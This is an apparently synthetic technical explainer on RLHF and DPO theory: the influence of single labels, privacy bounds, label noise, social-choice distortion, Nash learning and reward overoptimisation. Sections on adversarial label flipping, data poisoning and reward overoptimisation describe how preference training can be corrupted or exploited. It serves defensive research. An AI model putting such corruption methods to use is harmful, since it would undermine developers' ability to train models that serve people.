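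| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes have the same limits, and otherwise either can win |

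A small example shows how DPO can do worse when the policy is the limiting part. Suppose a good response has probability 1% and reward 1, a mediocre one has probability 49.5% and reward 0.2, and a poor one has probability 49.5% and reward 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ. Before normalisation, it multiplies the probability of the good response by exp(θ) and that of the poor one by exp(0.3θ), and leaves the mediocre one unchanged. A positive θ makes the good response more likely, but it also makes the poor response more likely than the mediocre one.

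About 96% of the comparisons between different responses pair the mediocre one with the poor one. With β = 0.1, DPO fits them by setting θ to about −2.6, which lowers the good response's probability to 0.1%. RLHF first learns all three rewards correctly, then chooses the θ that maximises the penalised objective. This θ is about 14, and it raises the good response's probability to 99.7%. DPO uses its limited capacity to rank responses that are common in the data, even though a good policy would hardly ever give them.

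New comparisons do not always close this gap. Shi and colleagues give a case where online DPO still falls short of RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss follow the penalised objective. But when the two classes have the same limits, online DPO can beat both standard methods, because it fits the reward to the current policy's responses.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order √(k·log d/n). For d = 10,000, k = 5 and n = 100,000, these expressions are 0.1 and about 0.02. The first falls faster as n grows and is smaller beyond about two million comparisons, so the bounds no longer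 show an advantage for RLHF there.

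## How much can one label, or a small share of the labels, change the model?

A single comparison should hardly matter when the reward is learned from hundreds of thousands of them. The earlier limit of exp(R/β) on the change in odds applies to the whole dataset. The tilted distribution also gives a limit for a single comparison, which is usually far smaller.

### The bound for one label

Suppose a developer trains twice, on datasets that differ in one label. The two learned rewards, r and r′, differ by at most Δ on every response. Both runs use the same reference model and the same β, and both reach their exact optima, π and π′. Dividing one tilted distribution by the other cancels π_ref:

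π(y)/π′(y) = exp((r(y) − r′(y))/β) · Z′/Z

The first factor is at most exp(Δ/β). Z′ and Z are sums over the same responses, and each term of Z′ is at most exp(Δ/β) times the matching term of Z, so the second factor is also at most exp(Δ/β). Changing one label therefore multiplies or divides the probability of any response by at most exp(2Δ/β). The odds of any behaviour also change by at most this factor.

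The KL divergence between the two policies is also small. π is π′ tilted by the difference r − r′, which has a range of at most 2Δ. Setting R = 2Δ in the earlier ceiling of R²/(8β²) gives

KL(π‖π′) ≤ Δ²/(2β²)

The table shows these limits for β = 0.1 when each label shifts the reward by at most 0.001 and all the changed labels push the same way, so that their effects add:

| Changed labels | Largest change in odds | A 1% behaviour rises to at most | KL divergence at most (nats) |
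|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times | 1.02% | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 1.22 times | 1.2% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 7.4 times | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 485 million times | over 99.99% | 20 |

Changing 1,000 labels, only 1% of a dataset of 100,000, could change the odds by a factor of exp(20), or 485 million, which amounts to no protection. The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the 1,000 changes pushed in random directions, they would mostly cancel. Their combined effect would typically be about 32 times that of one label, and the odds would change by a factor of about 1.9.

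The limit applies to helpful labels too. If only one labeller notices a rare but serious fault, the trained model will show that fault almost as often as it would have without the label.

### What determines Δ

In the nervous speaker example, 73 of 100 people chose the warm response, and the fitted reward gap was log(73/27), or 0.995. With one more vote for the warm response, it would have been log(74/26), or 1.046. The next table shows how the influence of one vote falls as the number of votes grows:

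| Votes on the pair | Votes for the warm response | Change in the reward gap | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 → 8 | 0.54 | 219 times |
| 100 | 73 → 74 | 0.051 | 1.67 times |
| 1,000 | 730 → 731 | 0.0051 | 1.05 times |
| 10,000 | 7,300 → 7,301 | 0.00051 | 1.005 times |

The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, so we can split the change in the gap equally between the two responses. Their rewards then move by Δ in opposite directions, which changes the gap by 2Δ.

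Other comparisons reduce a label's influence only if they bear on the same question. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, but only ten show whether people like breathing exercises. Unless other comparisons share the relevant features, each of those ten labels has about as much influence as a label in the first row.

One vote also shifts the gap more when the votes are nearly unanimous. The shift is roughly 1/(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p the share for one side, so one vote has about 20 times as much effect when 99% of people agree as when 73% do. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that this sensitivity extends to predictions about other pairs. For example, if 99% of people prefer response A to response B, and 99% prefer C to B, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split between A and C. If the first figure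 rises to 99.9%, it predicts that 91% will prefer A to C.

A penalty on large weights in the reward fit limits Δ even where data are scarce. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves this for a class of models that includes logistic regression, and a Bradley-Terry fit with a linear reward is a logistic regression. Changing one entry in a dataset of n entries moves the fitted weights by at most 2/(nΛ), where Λ is the strength of a quadratic penalty. With n = 100,000 and Λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.002. But the penalty also shrinks the learned reward towards zero. With these values, it would shrink the reward by about 80% if the comparisons were spread evenly over 100 features.

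No comparable formula exists for a large neural network. Researchers can instead estimate a label's effect with influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one data point had more or less weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to detect biased labels in preference data.

A small Δ can still change a close ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to public votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes, selected for their influence, changed the top-ranked model. The study concerns rankings of models, not rewards for training, but a tiny change in reward could likewise make best-of-N switch between two responses with nearly equal rewards. The same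 change would only slightly alter how often a KL-penalised policy gives each response.

### One label and differential privacy

Differential privacy formalizes the same idea. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one entry in its data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). When ε is small, someone who sees the outcome learns almost nothing about any single entry.

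The exponential mechanism achieves this by weighting each output by exp(ε·q/(2Δ)), where q is the output's score and Δ is the most that one entry can change it. Setting ε = 2Δ/β turns the exponent into q/β, which gives the tilted distribution with a uniform reference model. The guarantee is the same for any other reference model, because π_ref cancels from the ratio. A response sampled from the penalised optimum is therefore private to some degree without any added noise.

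Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, work out ε for preference training. They assume that the true reward is linear in d known features, that people choose according to Bradley-Terry, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The main result protects only the labels and treats prompts and responses as public. If the comparisons cover every feature direction about equally well,

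ε = (2 + 2·exp(2B))·d/(nβ)

up to a constant that depends on the coverage. Here B limits the size of the rewards, which lie between −B and B. With a reward range of 1, 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, ε is 0.074, so one label changes any probability by a factor of at most 1.08. With 4,000 features, roughly the width of the last layer in a seven-billion-parameter model, ε is about 3 and the factor is 20.

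The worst-covered direction determines the guarantee. If no comparison provides information about some feature, the bound is infinite. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version with a smaller ε that may fail with probability δ. This version uses a pessimism penalty to steer the policy away from poorly covered responses, but it still needs some data in every direction. Its δ also includes the huge number of possible responses as a factor, so only a very strong penalty would make δ small.

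The guarantee covers one sampled response. For T responses, ε becomes T·ε under the simplest rule for combining them, so 100 responses raise ε from 0.074 to 7.4 and the factor from 1.08 to about 1,700. The guarantee does not cover releasing the model's weights, because someone with the weights can calculate the probability of any response directly and detect a change of a few per cent that a single sample would not reveal.

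Real training also does not reach the exact optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that if the log-probability of every response is within some error of its ideal value, ε increases by twice that error. That condition is hard to check for a language model because it applies even to responses that almost never occur.

A developer who wants to release the weights can protect the labels earlier. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the fitting of the reward model private. Another option is randomised response, which flips some labels at random before the developer sees them. At ε = 1, it leaves each label unchanged with probability 73%. Anything the developer then computes from these labels, including the weights, has the same protection. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) shows that ordinary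 maximum likelihood, adjusted for the known flip rate, is close to the best possible method for such labels. At ε = 1, the error bound is 2.2 times as large as without privacy, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons.

### Random errors

This kind of noise does limited damage because it doesn't favour any particular response. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found without noise still held, with a slightly looser fit.

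Extra random label flips make preferences look weaker than they are. If 73% of people prefer the warm response and 10% of labels then flip, the recorded share is 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%, or 68.4%. The fitted reward gap falls from 1 to 0.77, but the warm response still gets the higher reward.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this when the developer knows the flip rate q, which in practice means tuning it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

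[(1 − q)·(loss with the recorded label) − q·(loss with the opposite label)] / (1 − 2q)

At a flip rate of q, the correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels for the same accuracy. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the denominator is zero, and the labels contain no information.

### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

More data cannot always correct errors that favour one side. Suppose 10% of the labels come from people who want to mislead the developer, and the recorded votes are split evenly between the warm and the blunt response. This could happen if 55.6% of the honest labellers prefer the warm response and all the bad labels favour the blunt one, or if only 44.4% of the honest labellers prefer the warm response and all the bad labels favour it. Collecting more votes would not show which case is true. The warm response's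 true reward minus the blunt one's is 0.22 in the first case and −0.22 in the second, so any policy must fall at least 0.11 short of the best reward in one of them.

Weng and colleagues prove a guarantee for this situation. Each label is bad with probability α, which can be anything below one half, and bad labels can follow any pattern. Leaving out constants, a variant of χPO falls short of a policy π′ by at most

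κ·(√(log|Π|/n) + α), where κ = exp(2·R_max)·(V/R_max)·√C(π′)

The other symbols are defined as in the χPO theorem. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Apart from the factor κ, no algorithm can do better.

The guarantee allows any share of bad labels below one half, but a few percent can be enough to make it uninformative. With R_max = 1, V = 2 and C = 5, κ is about 33. Bad labels then add 0.33 to the bound if they make up 1% of the data, and about 1, the whole range of the reward, if they make up 3%. The variant also replaces the usual logarithmic loss with a squared one, which limits how much a single label can contribute. Weng and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for the logarithmic loss, which standard reward models and DPO use.

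In this theorem, the bad labels are scattered at random. Someone who chooses which comparisons to change may do more harm with the same number, by targeting a feature that few other comparisons bear on. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows for an adversary who inspects the data and alters a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the responses themselves. The method fits a linear reward to the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that the reward explains best, so the developer has to know ε or an upper limit on it.

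The strongest guarantee from Mandal and colleagues bounds the loss roughly in proportion to ε, the share of bad comparisons. It requires coverage of every feature direction, measured by ξ, which must be at least 5ε. If feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/d for d features. With 100 features, the theorem then applies only if at most 0.8% of comparisons are bad, and with 4,000 the limit is 0.02%. Under weaker coverage assumptions, they prove bounds that grow as √ε or ε^(1/4), which are much larger than ε when ε is small. When ε is 1%, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32.

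### Limiting the influence of each comparison in DPO

The effect of flipping a label is easy to calculate in DPO, because each label's weight is the model's probability for the opposite choice. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8, the label pushes the model toward that choice with weight 0.2. After a flip, the label pushes it toward the other choice with weight 0.8. The total change is 1, whatever the probability.

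In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) apply this fact to policies that learn only weights on fixed features. The most that a flip can change the gradient then depends only on β and on how much the features of the two responses differ, so it is known before training. Their defence removes the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, without trying to identify which labels are bad. They bound the KL divergence from the policy that clean data would have produced, provided that at most K labels are bad. The bound is weaker where the loss is nearly flat, because a small change in the gradient then moves the policy a long way.

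The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the flips were on the most influential comparisons, the KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.155 nats for ordinary DPO and 0.018 with the defence. This is the best case for the defence, because the comparisons it removes are the ones where the flips were. With a different pattern of flips, the divergence was only 9% lower than for DPO with the same regularisation. When few labels are bad, the defence can do more harm by discarding good comparisons than the flips would do.

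The number of bad examples may also be a better measure than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of bad examples affected models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The experiments were on pretraining, but they fit the point about Δ, because clean data on other subjects may do little to reduce a bad example's effect.

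### When one person supplies many labels

A bound on the effect of one label guarantees little about the effect of a labeller who supplies many. Changing k entries instead of one raises the privacy factor from exp(ε) to exp(kε), a rule called group privacy that *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) states formally. If 40 contractors share 100,000 comparisons equally, each supplies 2,500 labels. With ε = 0.074 per label, the factor for one contractor is about exp(185).

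A labeller with that much influence may gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that labellers can manipulate existing methods in this way. It also shows that any method that fully prevents such gains will, in the worst case, produce a policy that achieves at most 1/k of the total benefit that the best policy would give k labellers. For 40 labellers, that is 2.5%. One such method follows a single labeller's preferences and ignores everyone else's, which works badly when the others want the opposite.

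## What can comparisons not reveal about what people want?

Many of the limits so far shrink as a developer collects more comparisons, but some gaps remain even with unlimited data. One of these gaps is harmless. Bradley-Terry uses only reward differences, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts.

The tilted distribution does not depend on this constant. Adding c to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(c/β), and dividing by Z removes the factor. The constant matters only for other uses of the reward, such as deciding whether a response is good enough to show.

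### Strength of preference

Training requires an estimate of how much better one response is than another. A Bradley-Terry fit infers this from how often people choose each one, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice rates can badly misrepresent how much people care about a difference. For example, nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. If 99% of people choose the better response in both cases, the fitted reward gap is 4.6 in both, although people care far more about the medical advice.

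This does no harm if the model can give the better response to both prompts, but it matters when the improvements compete, for example for a shared KL budget. Suppose the better response to each prompt starts with a probability of 10% and the total budget is 2.3 nats. With equal reward gaps, training splits the budget evenly and raises each probability to 74%. If the developer knew that the medical error mattered 500 times as much, the best policy would use nearly the whole budget on that prompt and give the accurate answer almost every time.

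Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model if it is given only which response a person prefers, because two sets of preferences can produce identical labels and still favour different models. The theorem is about one person's preferences, so it would hold even if everyone agreed. They also followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. They present this as evidence that some improvements come at the expense of others, though overfitting could explain some of the increases.

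### Can noisy choices reveal strength?

The theorem assumes that people always pick the response they prefer. Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries information, because people waver more between responses they value almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that if all the choices came from one set of rewards and followed the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood with unlimited data would recover those rewards up to a constant.

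This works only if label noise depends on how much a difference matters, but it may often depend more on how easy the difference is to see. Many people would miss a wrong drug dose, so labels could be noisier for the dose than for the spelling mistake. Large reward gaps are also hard to tell apart, as the sample-size bounds showed, and a few careless labels can hide the difference between them. Most datasets contain each pair only once, so the developer has to estimate its choice rate from other pairs.

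Whitfill and Slocum also measured strength of preference directly. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs and stated how much they would pay to get the better response over the worse one. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a DPO model trained only on choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label. They add that the amounts have thinner tails than the logistic curve behind Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, which assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair but allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs.

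A further problem remains even if Bradley-Terry predicts every choice perfectly. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B. In the usual form of the model, A's reward is higher by log 9, or 2.2. The same model also has a form with positive scores:

P(a preferred to b) = u(a)/(u(a) + u(b))

Here A's score is nine times B's. The two forms make identical predictions when r = log u, so comparisons cannot determine whether a developer should average r or u over prompts. If the developer should average u, the constant that could be harmlessly added to r on each prompt becomes an unknown multiplier. The scores could be 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt and 0.009 and 0.001 on another, and people would choose A equally often on both.

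### An election among ways of answering

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves an impossibility theorem that relies on this unknown multiplier. In the paper's setup, pretraining leaves a language model with m ways of answering, called circuits. One circuit might answer directly and another might check every step. Further training changes only which circuit handles which prompt. The language model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and treats all prompts in a category alike.

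The researchers compare this to an election in which prompts are the voters and circuits are the candidates. Categories are the electoral districts, because all prompts in a category share one outcome. An election counts how voters rank the candidates, but not how much each voter has at stake.

Voting theorists measure the resulting loss by distortion:

distortion = (highest average utility of any available policy) / (average utility of the chosen policy)

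Utility means the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable utility to the utility the method achieves, so a method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

Suppose a direct answer has utility 1 on eight prompts out of ten and 0 on the other two, while a careful answer has utility 0.95 on all ten. The direct answer wins 80% of the comparisons, but its average utility is 0.8. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, training on these comparisons makes it answer directly, even though the careful answer's average utility is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, times as high.

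Worst-case distortion is much larger with noiseless comparisons. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that it can grow at least as fast as √m, even if the utilities of the circuits add up to 1 on every prompt. In Theorem 3.4, they drop that restriction and let choices follow the formula with u above. Distortion can then grow in proportion to m, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem covers every pretrained model and every learning algorithm, even one that knows the exact choice rate for every pair of circuits on every prompt, but it requires far more prompts than circuits or categories.

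The proof constructs a bad case in four steps:

1. Divide the prompts at random into k groups, where k can be as large as m. Because there are so many prompts, every category contains a similar share of each group, however the model sorts them.
2. On prompts in group i, let circuit i beat every other circuit almost every time. These choice rates determine the ratios between utilities on a prompt, but not their size.
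3. Let the algorithm choose a policy. In each category, at least one of the k circuits gets a probability of at most 1/k.
4. Now set the sizes. In each category, give the prompts that need this neglected circuit utilities of up to 1, and give all other prompts utilities near zero. The choice rates stay the same.

The trained policy gets roughly 1/k of the available utility, so with ten circuits it could lose about 90%. The theorem shows only that such a case exists, not that it is typical. The result also assumes that u is the right quantity to average. If r is the right quantity instead, exact choice rates determine every difference in r between responses to the same prompt, which is enough to find the best policy. The comparisons cannot show which assumption is correct.

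### Why reasoning may suffer more

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi think preference labels mainly suppress robust strategies, which give good results across many prompts but often lose comparisons on a single one. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to check and redo its own steps. Backtracking helps solve some hard problems but wastes the reader's time on easy ones. When DeepSeek-R1 answered ten problems, the vast majority of its backtracking corrected no real error, which suggests that the model cannot predict when it will need to backtrack.

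This resembles the careful answer in the example above. Instruction-following and safety training have less of this problem if the better behaviour also wins on most individual prompts.

To test whether labellers penalise backtracking, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, pairs of correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without. When both answers were the shortest of their kind, it preferred the one without backtracking 72% of the time on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 56% of the time on LiveBench, which included logic puzzles. With minimal instructions, the figures were 78% and 70%.

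The experiment shows that unnecessary backtracking has a downside. It is weaker evidence about the overall effect of preference training, because both answers in every pair were correct. This excludes cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, which a labeller who noticed the difference would probably reward. For problems with checkable answers, developers can avoid the issue by rewarding correctness directly. The concern is greater for tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where people have to judge the result.

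### People who want different things

In the election above, the voters were prompts and labellers never disagreed, but disagreement between people causes a similar loss. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when people disagree, a single Bradley-Terry reward, fitted with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison pool, which voting theorists call the Borda score. This is because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal the observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the same ranking.

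The response with the highest Borda score need not have the highest average utility. Let each person choose according to Bradley-Terry with their own utilities:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(γ·(u(a) − u(b)))

The number γ measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At γ = 5, a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases.

Suppose that 20% of nervous speakers have a stammer. A special exercise gives them utility 1, and every ordinary response gives them 0. The other 80% get 0.1 from any ordinary response and 0 from the exercise. With γ = 5, people choose the exercise over an ordinary response almost exactly half the time, and they also split evenly between any two ordinary responses. An algorithm that receives one anonymous choice per person therefore cannot identify the exercise. If there are many ordinary responses, it will almost certainly pick one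 of those, with an average utility of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the exercise.

The loss arises because choice rates flatten out as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves the choice rate from 50% to 62%, but a gap of 1 moves it only to 99%, so mild preferences count for too much relative to strong ones.

Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

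(γ/4) / (σ(γ) − 1/2)

For RLHF without a KL limit, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number:

| γ | How often people choose utility 1 over utility 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noise helps here. When choices are very noisy (small γ), the choice rate is nearly a straight-line function of the utility gap, so average choice rates reveal average utilities. Real labellers are probably not that noisy. The agreement rate in the OpenAI project implied a typical gap of about 1.6 on the γ scale, and γ is higher than that because it corresponds to the largest possible gap. If labellers disagreed partly because their tastes differ, each labeller's choices would be more reliable and γ would be higher still.

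A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose γ = 5 and there are three responses, a, b and c, whose utilities are 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of people and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so RLHF ranks b above a if nearly all comparisons involve c. If the reference model also almost never gives c, a modest KL budget leaves a choice between a and b. RLHF then favours b, even though its average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19.

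Gölz and colleagues show that this loss can grow exponentially with γ. Their construction needs a comparison pool very different from the reference model. It remains open how bad RLHF can be under a KL limit when people compare the reference model's own responses.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no reward can even reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses to the nervous speaker as follows:

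| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gentle advice | Breathing exercise | Opening line |
| 2 | Breathing exercise | Opening line | Gentle advice |
| 3 | Opening line | Gentle advice | Breathing exercise |

Two thirds of people prefer the advice to the exercise, two thirds prefer the exercise to the opening line, and two thirds prefer the opening line to the advice. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to score the advice higher than itself. If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Training on that reward keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

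Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single score. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P(π preferred to π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, so no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each response with probability one third. A policy that always gave the same response would lose to some other response in two thirds of comparisons. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a policy against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty on both policies.

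Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best guarantee in the table for any reference model and any KL budget. The proof is short. Let U be the average utility of the Nash policy and U* the highest average utility within the budget. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that achieves U*. The shape of the choice curve also limits how far its win rate can exceed one half:

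0 ≤ win rate − 1/2 ≤ (γ/4)·U − (σ(γ) − 1/2)·U*

Rearranging gives U*/U ≤ (γ/4)/(σ(γ) − 1/2).

Nash learning still doesn't account for how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose group 3 gets utility 1 from its first choice, the opening line, while groups 1 and 2 get only 0.1 from theirs, and all other utilities are close to zero. Always giving the opening line has an average utility of 0.33, while the equal mixture has 0.13. The method also doesn't guarantee every group a share of the responses. If 51% of people prefer one response to every other, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that response.

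### Why covering one good policy is no longer enough

Covering one good policy can be enough under Bradley-Terry, but not for general preferences. The χPO paper proves this with two problems in which the reference model gives every response of an unbeaten policy at least half as often as that policy does. No matter which algorithm is used or how many comparisons it gets, the policy it learns falls short of unbeaten by at least a fixed amount in at least one of the problems.

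For example, suppose the reference model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people are evenly split between A and B. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so always giving A is unbeaten. In the other world, B beats C 75% of the time and C always beats A, so always giving B is unbeaten.

The data contain only comparisons of A with B, so they look the same in both worlds. A policy that mixes A and B equally loses to C 62.5% of the time in either world. The safest choice is to give all three responses equally often, but some rival still wins 58% of the time. This could not happen under Bradley-Terry, because an even split between A and B would mean they have the same reward and do equally well against C.

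To tell whether a policy is unbeaten, a developer needs to know how it fares against its rivals, so the data must cover them too. The χPO paper gives an algorithm that works if, for every policy, the data cover some rival that does nearly as well against it as its strongest rival does.

Wu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for the KL-penalised version of the game. They show that covering a single policy is enough, and that the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε. The results are compatible because the penalty also limits the rivals. In the example, a rival that used C would be infinitely far from the reference model, so its penalty would be infinite. As in their Bradley-Terry result, though, the penalty limits rivals only weakly when β is small, so the guarantee can still require a huge number of comparisons.

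### Asking for more than a choice

The missing information is mostly about how strong preferences are, so Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest adding a small number of numerical scores. They cite a voting rule that uses about log² m scores to keep distortion below a constant, whereas distortion is at least √m with rankings alone. For 1,000 circuits, log² m is about 48, leaving out constants, while there are 499,500 pairs to compare. Voters correspond to prompts here, so a developer would need such scores for each prompt. The scores must also track true utility, and the researchers leave open how to design and calibrate them. Telling labellers to declare a tie unless one response is much better would take less effort, but this suits only tasks where success is close to all or nothing.

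The payment question is one way to collect such scores. Labellers told Whitfill and Slocum that it made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. With enough accurate answers, one can identify the best available model by fitting a reward to the amounts. However, the amounts were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This removes differences in how freely people spend imaginary money, but also any real differences in how much they care.

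Asking each person two similar questions can also help. Single choices split evenly whether everyone is indifferent between two responses or half the people strongly prefer each. With two questions, an indifferent person gives matching answers half the time, while someone who picks their favourite 98% of the time gives matching answers 96% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population. Response times and choices among three responses can provide similar information.

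The training method has to use this information. RLHF and Nash learning pool all comparisons without tracking who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound in the table still applies to both when each person answers several questions.

One comparison per user can be more useful if the developer already knows something about the users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that responds differently to known, possibly overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. As the amount of data grows, the policy achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

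They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning the ratings into one noiseless choice per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Learning one policy for everyone therefore served that group worse than random choice did. The loss from Nash learning was still far below its theoretical worst case, which is infinite when choices are noiseless. But the test included only four options, and the researchers had seen some of the ratings when they chose the groups.

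## What happens when the learned reward is wrong?

Suppose a model gives a particular flawed response, such as a confident answer with an invented source, once in 10,000 attempts. The response's true reward is −1, but its learned reward is 1. Every other response has a reward of 0 under both. The learned reward looks very accurate on average, with a mean absolute error of only 0.0002 over the model's responses.

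With a weak penalty, training on the learned reward still goes badly wrong. The tilt multiplies the odds of the flawed response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 this factor is 148, and the optimal policy gives the flawed response 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the policy gives the flawed response 69% of the time, so the average learned reward is 0.69 and the average true reward is −0.69.

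Training could only do harm in this example, because the model had nothing to gain. Now suppose that 20% of its responses are warm ones that score 0.5 on both rewards. The exact optimum changes with β as follows:

| Penalty strength β | KL divergence (nats) | Flawed responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.05% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
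| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.13 | 1.29 | 2.1% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 6.7% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 8.29 | 92% | 0.96 | −0.88 |

The table shows overoptimisation, with the learned reward rising in every row while the true reward peaks near β = 0.13 and then falls. Warm responses gain probability first because they are common. The flawed response has a higher learned reward but is rare, so it matters only once the penalty is weak enough for the tilt to make up for its rarity.

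### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Tracking the true reward with human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, to most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the rewards given by both the smaller models and the six-billion-parameter model.

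Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(a − b·log d)

The fitted constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

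The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not change the true reward at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

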